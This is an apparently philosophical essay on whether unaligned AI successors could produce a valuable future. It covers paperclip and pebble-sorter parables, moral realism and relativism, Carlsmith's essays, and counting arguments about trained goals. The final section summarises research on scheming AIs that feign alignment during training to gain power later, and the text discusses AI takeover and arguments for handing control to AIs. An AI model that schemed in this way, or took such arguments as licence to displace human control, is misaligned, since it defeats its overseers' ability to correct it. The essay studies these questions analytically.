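In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that what is good for a person depends on the plan of life that person would choose after careful thought with full information. He tested this by imagining an intelligent man who supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls expected us to look for another explanation first, such as a neurosis. But if the man really enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and nobody can change this, Rawls accepted that a life built around counting grass is good for him.

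Rawls was talking about what is good for one man, and he didn't say that a world of grass-counters would be as good as the present one. A person can agree that the man should have his lawns and still think it would be a great pity if people like him replaced everyone else who might have lived. The same distinction applies to the contented sorters. If their satisfaction counts for anything, and there are trillions of them, their future is not nearly worthless, but an opponent can still say that it contains much less of value than the future could have contained. People who object to the Superhappies in *Three Worlds Collide* already make this kind of complaint. It is harder to defend than a complaint about paperclips, because it requires a comparison with what humans would really do with the same galaxies.

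The happy version also doesn't explain why the machine would keep happy sorters. If it wants only heaps, and unfeeling sorters would build them with fewer resources, it has no reason to. Soares's puppet-show AI had itself dismantled for a similar reason. The satisfaction would last only if the machine valued it, or if sorters who felt nothing couldn't do the job as well. Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds and may be hard to leave out, but that is a factual claim about minds that nobody can check by inventing another version of the story.

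### Sparing the people

Suppose next that the machine feels nothing, as in the first version of the story, but kills nobody. It leaves the Solar System alone and turns everything beyond Neptune into grey heaps. All the people on Earth and their descendants live long, comfortable lives.

Most of the horror is gone, although a cosmopolitan would still regret losing everything that people, or aliens, might have done with those galaxies. That regret goes too if the heaps appear only in places that no living thing could ever have reached. Soares and Bensinger count a universe of squiggles as no worse than an empty one, so by their standard these heaps do no harm. The original version therefore frightened people because of the killing and the waste of what might have existed instead, not because of the heaps.

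It matters which of these details a listener is reacting to. Someone appalled mainly by the killing has been reminded that killing everyone would be terrible, which almost everyone knew before hearing a story about pebbles. Their reaction doesn't show whether the future afterwards would be worth having.

An experiment suggests that deaths can distract people from this second question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most participants thought the difference between the first two was greater than that between the last two. They apparently gave more weight to the immediate deaths than to the loss of every later generation. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, more participants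 said extinction would be especially bad. A majority said so after reading that humanity would otherwise have had an extremely good future.

No machines took over in these scenarios, so the results don't show how people would judge an AI successor. They do suggest that someone telling a story about the value of the future should leave out the massacre, or at least tell a second version without it.

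### Varying the heaps and the rule

The two remaining details, which people often confuse, are whether the result is monotonous and whether the goal is simple.

The first detail to check is monotony. In a version of the story without it, the machine still kills everyone and feels nothing, but it never builds the same heap twice. One heap is a spiral of amber, and another is a tower of river stones balanced on a single point. Nobody sees them. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to consider two worlds that no one would ever visit, one as beautiful as they could imagine and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Anyone who agrees will see some worth in the amber spiral. Moore later gave up the idea that anything could be good in itself without consciousness, and people who agree with his later view will think the variety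 adds no value.

Suppose instead that the goal is no longer simple. The heaps are all alike again, but the rule that specifies them fills ten million pages and can't be shortened. It mentions the age of each pebble, the order in which the machine lays them down and the pull of the nearest moon. The planets look exactly as they did in the first version, so it is hard to see why the rule's complexity should make anyone feel better about them.

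A simple goal can produce great variety ("never build the same heap twice" is only six words), and a complicated goal can produce endless copies of a single object. So the claim that a real AI would have complicated goals is not very reassuring. Complexity could help indirectly. Christiano argues that a mind with many separate and messy preferences is more likely to have at least a slight concern for other creatures. But his argument is about probability, and the ten-million-page rule in this version includes no such concern.

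Changing one detail at a time can also hide how details affect one another. Variety adds little to a universe with nobody in it but may matter a great deal in one full of contented sorters. Many people think trillions of minds repeating one identical moment of satisfaction would be a poor use of the universe's resources. If the same minds built something new every day and took an interest in each other's work, the objection would be much weaker. Someone who tests variety only in the empty universe will wrongly conclude that it never matters.

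### Whether a stranger goal defeats the story

Christiano changed several details of the story at once in his 2023 discussion with Soares. He agreed that people can imagine sterile futures, such as replicators that spread through space repeating one pattern, and that thinking about these can weaken the feeling that we should respect the AIs we build. But he said this effect depends on the wildly unrealistic premise that whatever AIs bring about will be sterile and uninteresting. He suggested letting "paperclip" stand for something very weird that stirs no feeling in humans but comes from the same range of diverse desires that selection processes can produce. The intuition pump then "loses all force", he wrote, and he again felt that humans and AIs could have been in each other's places.

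Soares replied that he had written his second parable, about endlessly varied puppet shows, as a fairly direct answer to this thought. He wanted to show that complexity would not be enough to redeem the result. He had explained earlier in the discussion that some of the parable's absurdity was deliberate. The AI becomes superintelligent at the ding of an egg timer, which he hoped would make it obvious that he wasn't predicting how fast AI would improve.

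Christiano thought any force the parable had came instead from the AI's values still sounding silly and simple, which he took to be mostly deliberate exaggeration, and from the AI killing everyone along the way.

Soares makes his point with the amber spirals, which are as varied as anyone could want, yet many people would see no value in them without an observer. But his parable doesn't test Christiano's suggestion. Christiano asked for a goal that means nothing to humans, and left open whether it means anything to the AIs. In Soares's story, the AI never had feelings, nobody watches the puppets, and all life on Earth dies. Readers who find that bleak might still react differently to strange minds that care about what they are doing and have harmed no one.

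Christiano gave a good reason not to trust the feeling the parable produces, but his own claim goes too far, because his description fits two very different futures. In one, machines that think and feel have settled worlds that nobody else could use. They arrange stones by rules they have debated for ten thousand years. They grieve when a famous arrangement collapses, and a young machine may need a century to understand why an old arrangement is funny. No human can see the point. In the other future, the arrangements are identical, but the machines feel nothing and never take any interest in one another. The paperclip story loses its force against the first future, which might delight a cosmopolitan. It keeps much of its force against the second, at least for people who think a future is good only if somebody is there to live in it.

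The first future is a good reason to respect the machines and leave them to their stones, but even then it doesn't follow that people should let them have the Earth. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover would probably be a mistake.

People tend to laugh at paperclips and pebbles, so it is worth testing separately whether the silliness of the goal produces the reaction. Christiano provided such a test in an earlier piece that Barnett quotes. He wrote that some people compare AIs with children and picture them spreading through the universe making some weird equivalent of art. He thought it just as realistic to compare them with companies, and to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe doing its own weird version of maximising profit. Profit is a familiar goal and pursuing it is complicated, so the example is hard to dismiss as childish, but it is still hard to feel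 glad about that future. Barnett replies that the AIs in this PepsiCo could be conscious and might enjoy their work, which brings the argument back to sentience and enjoyment.

One reader who agreed with Soares but found his parables irritating tried to change only their tone by asking a chatbot for calmer versions. The reader needed about seven attempts to get one that didn't seem too silly to share. In that version, the AI first wants to carry out as many computations as possible, a goal Soares never mentioned, and the universe ends as a "cold, hollowed-out husk". Later attempts were closer, but the reader thought they still spoiled part of the point. It is evidently difficult to change the tone of a story like this without changing its events.

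### Companions and pattern-makers

Soares and Bensinger's way of sorting aliens, by whether they are conscious and whether they are "brethren" or squiggle maximizers, separates the details more tidily. If we call the brethren companions and the squiggle maximizers pattern-makers, the two questions give four combinations, which look like this when the species sorts pebbles:

| | Companion | Pattern-maker |
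|---|---|---|
| **Conscious** | Sorters who argue, invent and grieve over their stones | Sorters who enjoy making one identical heap after another |
| **Not conscious** | Sorters with a long history and a strange culture, but no experiences | A machine that makes grey heaps and feels nothing |

Soares thinks unconscious companions may be the most common aliens. He guesses that unconscious pattern-makers come next, followed by conscious companions and then conscious pattern-makers. The paperclip story, as people usually tell it, describes only the kind in the bottom right-hand corner, so a person can find it dreadful without having formed an opinion about the other three.

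The hardest case to judge is the unconscious companion. Soares thinks people might well be glad of such neighbours, who could be fascinating to talk to, but he also says that much of the value of alien civilisations might come from their dealings with ours. This supports an unconscious AI successor less than an unconscious neighbour, because if the successor left no humans behind, nobody would be there to find its conversation fascinating. The creatures would go on talking to each other, but their remarks would mean nothing to anyone, and it is doubtful that this differs much from Soares's puppet shows.

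Barnett's complaint about the paperclip stereotype is, in effect, that people let the unfeeling pattern-maker represent every case in the table. They assume that if unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share human preferences, has arbitrary goals, then its civilisation will be worth almost nothing. The contented sorters show that this inference is mistaken as it stands, because their goal is completely arbitrary and their lives may still be good.

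Barnett's Twitter poll is weak evidence that people reason this way, because those who answer such a poll mostly follow the person asking already, and they may not know what shapes their opinions. A more convincing test would give one group the story of the unfeeling machine and another the story of the happy sorters, then ask both how valuable they think unaligned AI would be. If the two groups gave very different answers about the same real technology, Barnett would have a strong case.

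He might be right about the stereotype even if the low estimates are correct. Someone can picture paperclips and also have good reasons to expect that an unaligned AI would feel nothing. Those reasons would have to come from the study of minds and of training, and would not depend on the story.

### Judgements about unrealistic cases

Some philosophers doubt that reactions to far-fetched cases are worth much, however carefully people vary the details. In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster discusses two objections to using such cases in ethics. One is that moral principles exist to guide action in the real world, so it doesn't matter if they give odd results in a world of ray guns and imaginary creatures. The other is that people formed their moral intuitions in ordinary life and may not have reliable ones about such remote cases.

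The first objection has little effect on the parables. People who tell them say something similar could really happen, and a principle such as "welcome whatever minds come after us" is explicitly about minds unlike any we have met. The second is more serious, because nobody has ever had to judge a galaxy, or a mind that plans brilliantly and feels nothing. Soares himself warns that people see minds everywhere and credit even the stick figures in a comic strip with rich inner lives. A listener may imagine the machine as cruel without noticing, and then react to that cruelty.

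*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes Dennett's rule of thumb that thought experiments become less useful the further they depart from reality. He dismisses philosophers who ask whether a cow's calf would be a shark if it matched a shark atom for atom. By his rule, the paperclip maximizer is more useful than Soares's time machine because it breaks no known law of nature. It departs from reality in how it gets its goal, and how far it departs depends on what training does.

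In *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi attacks the use of intuition pumps in general. One of his examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a woman who wakes up in hospital to find that kidnappers have connected her kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless she stays attached to him for nine months. It seems outrageous to say that she must stay, and Thomson uses that reaction in her defence of abortion. Mizrahi says that such arguments go from "it seems so" to "it is so". Philosophers who defend them often compare intuition with eyesight, which people generally trust. Mizrahi accepts the comparison but concludes that intuition about imaginary cases is unreliable, because consulting it is like consulting eyesight about an optical illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal.

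If that is right, a shudder at the puppet shows is no better as evidence than the impression that one of the lines is longer. But people who suspect an illusion can cover the arrowheads and look again, and changing one detail of a story is a similar check. It is a weaker one, because anyone can also measure the lines with a ruler, and we have no comparable way to measure the worth of a universe. It also doesn't follow that every imaginary case is a trick. Ordinary eyesight relies on unspoken assumptions about the world too, so Mizrahi would have to show that intuition pumps exploit such assumptions the way illusions do.

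He also mentions a different kind of reply, Herman Cappelen's 2012 argument that philosophers don't really use intuitions as evidence, though they often say they do. If Cappelen is right, we should judge their verdicts on the cases by the reasons they give. Soares thinks the puppet shows are worthless because nobody ever experiences or enjoys them, and a person can assess that reason without feeling anything about puppets. Reactions are also better evidence for the second step of the argument than for most philosophical claims, since this step is partly about what cosmopolitans themselves care about. They can be wrong about that too, but they at least have some direct access to it.

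Experiments have found that people's judgment of a story can depend on which story they read just before it. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg (2008) asked people whether a man knows the temperature if a change to his brain makes his beliefs about it always correct, though he has no idea why. People were more willing to say that he knows after reading a clear case of someone not knowing something, and less willing after a clear case of knowledge. The same could easily happen with stories about successors. The contented sorters may seem charming after the paperclip maximizer, which most people who enter this debate hear about first, but pitiful after the machines that debate stones for ten thousand years.

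## Checking whether the same reasoning counts against human values

Readers who laugh at the Pebblesorters see their morality from outside. They can describe the pebble sorting and guess how the species came to care about it, but that history gives no one else a reason to join in. A Pebblesorter could study humans the same way. It would find apes that weep over dead relatives, enjoy sounds at certain intervals, punish anyone who takes more than a fair share, and consider all of this extremely important. It could trace most of these habits to what helped the apes' ancestors survive and breed.

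One person discussing the story online was thinking how arbitrary and futile the Pebblesorters' values were, then realised that sorting would feel natural to anyone born to it. If looking at pebble-sorting from the outside discredits it, and looking at human values the same way discredits them just as well, people who tell the story to protect human values from AI successors may have undermined those values. A relativist accepts this conclusion, while Yudkowsky thinks it depends on a confusion about what "right" refers to. A moral realist thinks that at least some human values would still be justified when seen from the outside.

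### The relativist response

A relativist would say that human values are as arbitrary as the Pebblesorters'. On this view, a universe full of pebble heaps horrifies us only because of the values we happen to have, just as a heap of 91 pebbles horrifies the Pebblesorters because of theirs. If an AI successor replaces our projects with its own, one arbitrary goal has replaced another, and we have no grounds for complaint.

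The last step doesn't follow. In *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams attacked a similar inference, which he called the anthropologist's heresy. It starts from the claim that "right" only means "right for a given society" and concludes that it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another. But this "wrong" is meant to apply to every society, which the premise rules out. Likewise, if no standard holds for all minds, no standard forbids humans to object to the heaps. The Heap Relativists in Yudkowsky's story avoided this mistake. They didn't claim that AIs that favoured heaps of 8 would be wrong, but they still opposed building AIs that might favour them.

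A relativist can fairly object when opponents of succession call the successor mistaken. Those opponents can say only that they would hate what it did. That may be reason enough for someone deciding whether to build it, but it won't persuade anyone who feels differently.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also doubt that people should align AIs with human preferences, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Anyone who rules out a sadist's preferences is using some standard to judge them, so this objection isn't relativist.

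### Yudkowsky's account of "right"

Yudkowsky gave his own answer in several blog posts around the time of the pebble story, most fully in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). When a Pebblesorter asks whether a heap is correct, it is asking whether the heap's number is prime. Opinion doesn't affect the answer, so 91 was incorrect even when all of Biko's followers approved of it. Humans who ask whether an act is right are asking about a different and much longer standard, which covers happiness, fairness, freedom, friendship and much else. Nobody can write this standard out in full, but people can still be wrong about what it implies.

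On this account, we and the Pebblesorters don't disagree about what is right or about which heaps are correct. They never ask what is right, and anyone who can multiply 19 by 103 will agree with them that a heap of 1957 pebbles is incorrect. Asking which standard is better doesn't help, because "better" is one of our words and is already part of our standard.

This differs from relativism because rightness doesn't change when people's wishes do. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky considers an AI whose job is to give people what they want. It could succeed by altering people until they wanted something easy to supply. If "right" meant whatever people want at the time, this outcome would be right. Yudkowsky says "right" refers to the standard we have now, and by that standard the alteration is wrong. By the same reasoning, an AI successor could not make heaps good by teaching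 our grandchildren to love them.

A Pebblesorter philosopher could say all of this too, with "correct" in place of "right", and Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry. Some people feel cheated because they wanted to know whether caring about children is really superior to caring about primes, and he seems to have answered by pointing out what the words mean in their language.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this unease into an objection with a thought experiment. They adapted it from one by Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". Putnam argued that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. If one of them denied that water is H₂O, a visitor from Earth might disagree, but the dispute would end once both learned the chemistry.

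In papers from the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth to challenge a theory defended by Richard Boyd, among others. The theory holds that a moral word, much like "water", refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it. Suppose that on Earth this property fits a theory that judges acts by their consequences. On Moral Twin Earth it fits a theory of duties that hold whatever the consequences, perhaps because people there feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less. They otherwise use "right" as we do, to decide how to act and whom to blame. An Earthling says that it is right to break a promise to save a stranger from injury, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't. By Boyd's theory they are talking about different properties, so they don't contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons thought this was plainly wrong, because the two would think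 they disagreed about morality, and learning what regulated each other's words would not end the argument.

R. M. Hare made a similar point in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and learns that their word for "good" applies to people who collect more scalps than average. Hare thought the missionary and the cannibals would understand each other and disagree, because both use the word to commend people.

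Unlike Boyd, Yudkowsky ties "right" to a standard that people would recognise on reflection, but the Twin Earth case is easy to adapt to his theory. If Earthlings and Twin Earthlings each thought as carefully as possible and still ended up with different standards, then on his account their words would refer to different things, so they would not be contradicting each other. Anyone who shares Horgan and Timmons's reaction will count this against his theory.

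Few readers want to say that the Pebblesorters, whom Yudkowsky invented, hold a mistaken theory of ethics. Yet "correct" guides everything the Pebblesorters do, and they go to war over what is correct, so by Hare's test it is as much a moral word as "right". People seem to see a moral disagreement only when the two sides also care about roughly the same subjects, such as promises and injuries. Yudkowsky's account therefore sounds more natural the less a mind resembles ours. An AI successor that argued with us about guilt and sympathy would seem to be disagreeing with us about ethics.

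Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that two people may be in conflict without contradicting each other. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude, and gave the example of a couple who want to eat at different restaurants. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings want incompatible things, which would explain why they keep arguing. Defenders can also cite Janice Dowell, who argued in 2016 that knowing how to use our own words gives us no special authority about what words mean in an imaginary language. If either reply works, Moral Twin Earth doesn't refute Yudkowsky.

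But the first reply raises the possibility that some moral arguments between humans are also mere clashes of attitude. Yudkowsky thinks this is rare. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), he argues that humans share so much of their psychology that two people who disagree about ethics are usually asking the same question, and at least one of them is wrong.

### The realist response

A moral realist objects to an earlier step. Yudkowsky wrote the Pebblesorters so that nothing supports their taste for primes, but that doesn't show that nothing supports a dislike of agony. When someone tells the Pebblesorters that correct heaps are the prime ones, they will know what they have been doing but not why anyone should do it. Realists such as Parfit think agony is different, because how it feels gives anyone who understands it a reason to want it to stop. An observer who recorded only human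 behaviour and its evolutionary history would miss this reason. The Heap Relativists made a similar mistake when they took changing opinions about 91 for random drift.

Realists then have to explain how evolved creatures came to know such truths. Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes also matched independent moral truths. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied in 2012 that evolution readily explains why people favour their children and allies, but explains much less well why people would care equally about everyone's good. They think people reached that equal concern by reasoning.

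If they are right, cosmopolitan value would be easier to justify from the outside view than family loyalty or patriotism. A sceptic can answer that impartial concern may be an accidental extension of feelings that evolved towards neighbours, which would explain it without any moral truths. Even if the realist is right, a superintelligence that knew the moral truths might not be moved by them.

### Values "written in our hearts"

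Soares's argument against AI successors doesn't require moral realism. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he grants that the wish for minds everywhere to flourish is a human value rather than a fact about the universe, and that its breadth doesn't make it compelling to anyone else.

Soares thinks people have to make sure that AIs get concern for all minds, because nothing would bring it back if people neglected it. If it were a fact about the universe that any clever creature would discover, people could neglect it and expect their successors to find it again. He adds in a footnote that distant aliens may be doing delightful things in their own regions of space, but he still wants the resources within Earth's reach, perhaps a billion light years in each direction, to go towards love, beauty and wonder.

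He refers readers to Yudkowsky's posts for the underlying reasoning. A person who pulls a child off a railway line does it because the child would otherwise die, not because humans happen to approve of rescues, so learning why humans approve of them doesn't change the reason. It is also hard to find a reason to care less that doesn't come from a value the person already has. For example, someone embarrassed that a value is merely human is usually worried about being parochial, which a Pebblesorter would not consider a fault.

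Learning where a value came from can still weaken it. People who discover that advertising gave them a craving, or that their dislike of foreigners came from childhood gossip, often try to get rid of it because it conflicts with other things they care about, such as their health or fairness. On Soares's view, looking at values from the outside therefore helps people sort them, and cosmopolitan value does well because it conflicts with so little else that people would defend on reflection. But selfishness and partiality are part of human nature too, and not everyone who examines them will want to give them up.

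### Whether other humans would pass

So far, "our values" has meant values that all humans share. Carlsmith questions this in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asking whether humans might be paperclip maximizers by one another's standards.

Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. An AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with copies of one excellent experience. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the reasoning, two standards can agree about all the familiar cases because someone fitted both to those cases. A very powerful mind searches far beyond them, where the standards disagree, so the best outcome by one standard may be no better than a random outcome by the other. The near-miss rule for heaps, for example, checks only for division by 2, 3, 5 and 7. It correctly classifies every small heap, but when the number of pebbles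 has a hundred digits, only about one in fifty of the heaps it accepts is prime.

Carlsmith points out that nothing in this reasoning exempts humans. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with pleasant lives inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky has used both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that moral systems agree about everyday matters such as charity and theft but differ wildly when taken to extremes. In his examples, utilitarianism leads to filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality leads to singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even people devoted to pleasure might split into factions over slightly different definitions of it.

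Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without it, a person who takes fragility seriously enough may conclude that they can't trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, since a book or a bout of indigestion might change their values slightly.

Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he thinks a great many humans would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips. He uses it to show that the standard is absurdly demanding. People don't normally ask whether they would enjoy a universe that their neighbour had rearranged with unlimited power. They can live together without knowing the answer because checks and balances keep their neighbours from gaining such power. He therefore suggests treating the danger from AI partly as a problem about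 the balance of power.

He also warns that many AIs with different goals, such as making staples or drawing pins, might keep one another in check and still produce a dreary future with no humans in it, so somebody who cares about good things needs enough power to protect them.

A reader of the essay objected that if powerful strangers with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. The reader doubted that they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though each person on the less populated Earth would have a larger share of power. But they acknowledged that AIs might be worse than extra humans if the AIs were warlike or naturally formed a coalition against us.

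### Living with people who like paperclips

Carlsmith's next essay, *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), is about how to treat minds whose goals we don't share, such as "Clippy", the paperclip maximizer. Carlsmith observes that someone who cares only about producing the best possible pattern of matter, such as a strict utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible, has the same reason to kill everyone that Clippy has, because human bodies are never the most efficient use of atoms. Most people are different because they are nice in his sense, meaning that they give some weight to what other creatures want just because those creatures want it. They don't give it unlimited weight, or they would have to help sadists.

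To see what niceness requires, he imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, scrupulously obey the law, and spend their own money filling their garages and back gardens with paperclips. A liberal society tolerates stamp collectors and fans of noise music, and it has no better reason to interfere with this sect. But its members are unusually clever and hard-working. They make everyone richer, and after some decades they hold more power than all other groups combined, without having cheated anyone. He also supposes that they will always respect other people's rights and leave them very large gardens, but will use most of the galaxies for paperclips.

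Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, and compares an AI that kills people for their atoms to an invading army. People may use force against an invader that they may not use against a competitor with odd tastes. The pebble and paperclip stories can show that a future would be disappointing, but he doesn't think this justifies enslaving or destroying the minds that want it. Carlsmith thinks a man who woke up among peaceful, painless paperclip-makers on another planet should mostly leave them alone.

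Carlsmith applies the same thinking to Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligence would do what all living humans would want if they knew more and thought better, so far as their wishes would agree. Yudkowsky said the programmers should include everyone, not only themselves, partly to be fair and partly to avoid being jerks. Carlsmith argues that if people already shared the world with AIs that mattered morally, those reasons would plausibly apply to the AIs as well. Anyone who excluded the AIs because their values differ from ours would have the same reason to exclude many humans.

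He admits that niceness isn't enough for a good future. A perfectly lawful society could still lose love, joy and even consciousness if nobody with any power cared about keeping them.

### If they had made us

Carlsmith says that we should try to be creatures that aliens would not fear if they found they were about to create us. This is close to the reversal argument, which Christiano included in 2023 when he restated to Soares the position of people such as Sutton and Hanson. By his account, they think we shouldn't make AIs do our bidding forever just to ensure that human values win, because we wouldn't want to be treated that way if our situations were reversed. If Pebblesorters built humans in a laboratory and discovered that we cared about music and children, they would find our goals as arbitrary as we find theirs, but we would still hope that they didn't keep us as slaves.

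How much this proves depends on what created minds could reasonably ask for. If we were the created minds, we would ask our makers for our lives, our freedom and somewhere to live. It is much less clear that we could reasonably ask for their planet, or for every galaxy they might have reached. Kant objected in 1785 that a criminal could use the golden rule to argue against the judge sentencing him, since the judge wouldn't want to be punished either. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would like to have everything, but imagining ourselves in its position doesn't oblige us to give it everything.

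Soares is less confident than Christiano that humans would pass such a test. He guesses that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of helping it get what it wanted. Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help a creature and it hates the help, they notice and try something else.

Christiano explored a more limited version of the argument in a 2018 essay on when AI that doesn't share our preferences would make a good successor. He imagined simulating the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then showing its people the real world and giving them control of it. He found the golden rule compelling in this case because we could easily have been the people in the simulation. As a safeguard, he proposed testing, before letting them out, whether they would do the same for a simulated civilisation of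 their own if the alternative was a risk of extinction.

The test has to be strict, because trusting a civilisation that would hand control to anyone would be no better than picking one at random. A civilisation must therefore also check that its own successors would pass. One critic thought that predicting this about alien societies might be as hard as aligning an AI. Another thought that a civilisation able to pass would already be aligned with us in the respects that matter. The Ant Queen's Horde would certainly fail. The reversal argument is more plausible with this condition, but it then favours successors who would show others the same consideration, and no longer supports welcoming successors regardless of their goals. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* notes that Christiano also warns against too much sympathy for AIs, which could distract people from building ones that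 share our values.

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, puts humans in the AI's place. It presents seven short memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow brought under their direction. In the first, the narrator spears an anteater with deep satisfaction. Humans have never developed science, so they don't know what to do when disease destroys the ant colonies. In the sixth, laboratories cover Mars, and humanity is spreading through the galaxy solely to keep ants safe on Earth. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably enjoy travelling close to the speed of light, and the narrator is a junior engineer on the spaceships.

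Conitzer asks whether instructions from much simpler minds could guide a superintelligence well. He argues neither for nor against giving AIs their freedom, but he expects readers to feel sorry for the humans in the stories, and warns that special concern for our own species may distort our judgement of the stories. The narrators mostly seem content, so the pity must come largely from knowing what people could have done with their lives instead. That pity applies to AIs only if they too have something better to do than look after us.

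The second memoir gives the ants' side. The humans have found that killing anteaters satisfies them, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them. The ants would be better off without any humans, but they can't understand what an anteater farm is, even if someone tries to explain.

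## Checking how training gives an AI its goals

Step 4 of the argument is that AI built by present methods would probably have a goal that leads to a nearly worthless future. The stories can't show this, because their writers choose each mind's goals. Nobody can write a goal into a trained AI, but its developers choose the text it learns from, the examples it imitates and the behaviour they reward. Carlsmith notes that people often compare advanced AI with aliens on their way to Earth, and that the comparison is loose because "we get to build the aliens in question".

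### Counting possible goals

Many people who accept step 4 rely on a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, then we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of possible goals, so a superintelligence will probably have other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reason like this when they compare the chance of a humanlike goal with the chance of winning the lottery.

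Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI can end up with unintended goals even if its developers reward it for doing what they want. In their example, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm, or approving looks from its owner, and most likely it would end up with a mixture of such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different results if the AI became much smarter and had more options.

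Carlsmith discussed a related argument in a report on scheming, which means pretending to share the developers' aims in order to gain power and pursue other aims later. An AI that behaves well because it shares those aims must have fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well during training is a useful first step towards it. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest AIs that score well. Carlsmith admitted that the argument was not especially principled, but he thought it was a reason to give the possibility of scheming substantial weight unless somebody could explain why training would avoid it.

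### The reply of Belrose and Pope

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized Carlsmith's argument. They showed that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that neural networks can't generalize.

A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Belrose and Pope describe a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits (0 to 9,999) from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so a function that gets the 992 examples right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples are useless on new problems. By the counting argument, the network should have been useless on them too, but it learned to add.

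Networks are able to overfit, so that can't be the explanation either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues succeeded in training some to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks often had settings quite close to those of networks that generalised, but ordinary training still produced networks that generalised.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make dice to land evenly. It gives contradictory answers elsewhere, depending on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who divides tomorrow into "the Sun explodes" and "it doesn't" would get a 50% chance of an explosion. Training strongly favours some networks over others, so we can't predict which kind it will produce by counting the networks of each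 kind.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal that exists separately from its behaviour and could be swapped for another. In their view, called goal reductionism, an AI learns many habits triggered by different situations, and people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuit of a goal. They illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but in its pond it would catch just as many by snapping at small black dots. Fodor thought natural selection couldn't explain which of the two the frog aims at. Belrose and Pope reply that there may be no precise answer, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. They say AI developers have the same comparatively easy task.

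But a frog in a tank of black beads would go hungry if it snapped at every small dark thing, however we described its goal. An AI successor would face a similar problem, since its training could hardly include running a galaxy. Belrose and Pope accept that nobody yet knows which learned patterns will matter most in unfamiliar situations. So goal reductionism changes how we should state the worry about near misses but doesn't remove it.

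They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This estimate is from February 2024, before a number of relevant experiments on language models, and it covers only scheming. An AI could be open about its aims, or not know that they differ from ours, and still be a poor successor.

### Learning the rule for heaps

An invented example with heaps illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose the Pebblesorters show a learner every heap from 2 to 100 pebbles, tell it which 25 are correct, and then ask it to judge the heaps from 101 to 200. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to judge the new heaps. All of them are consistent with the heaps the learner has seen, but only one marks exactly the prime heaps as correct. If training picked one at random, the learner would get about half of the new heaps wrong.

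No sensible learning method would do this. Most of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns have no description much shorter than a list of a hundred verdicts, and networks usually favour simpler patterns. Only a few short rules fit the examples, such as accepting all primes, accepting only primes up to 100, and the near-miss rule, which checks only for division by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

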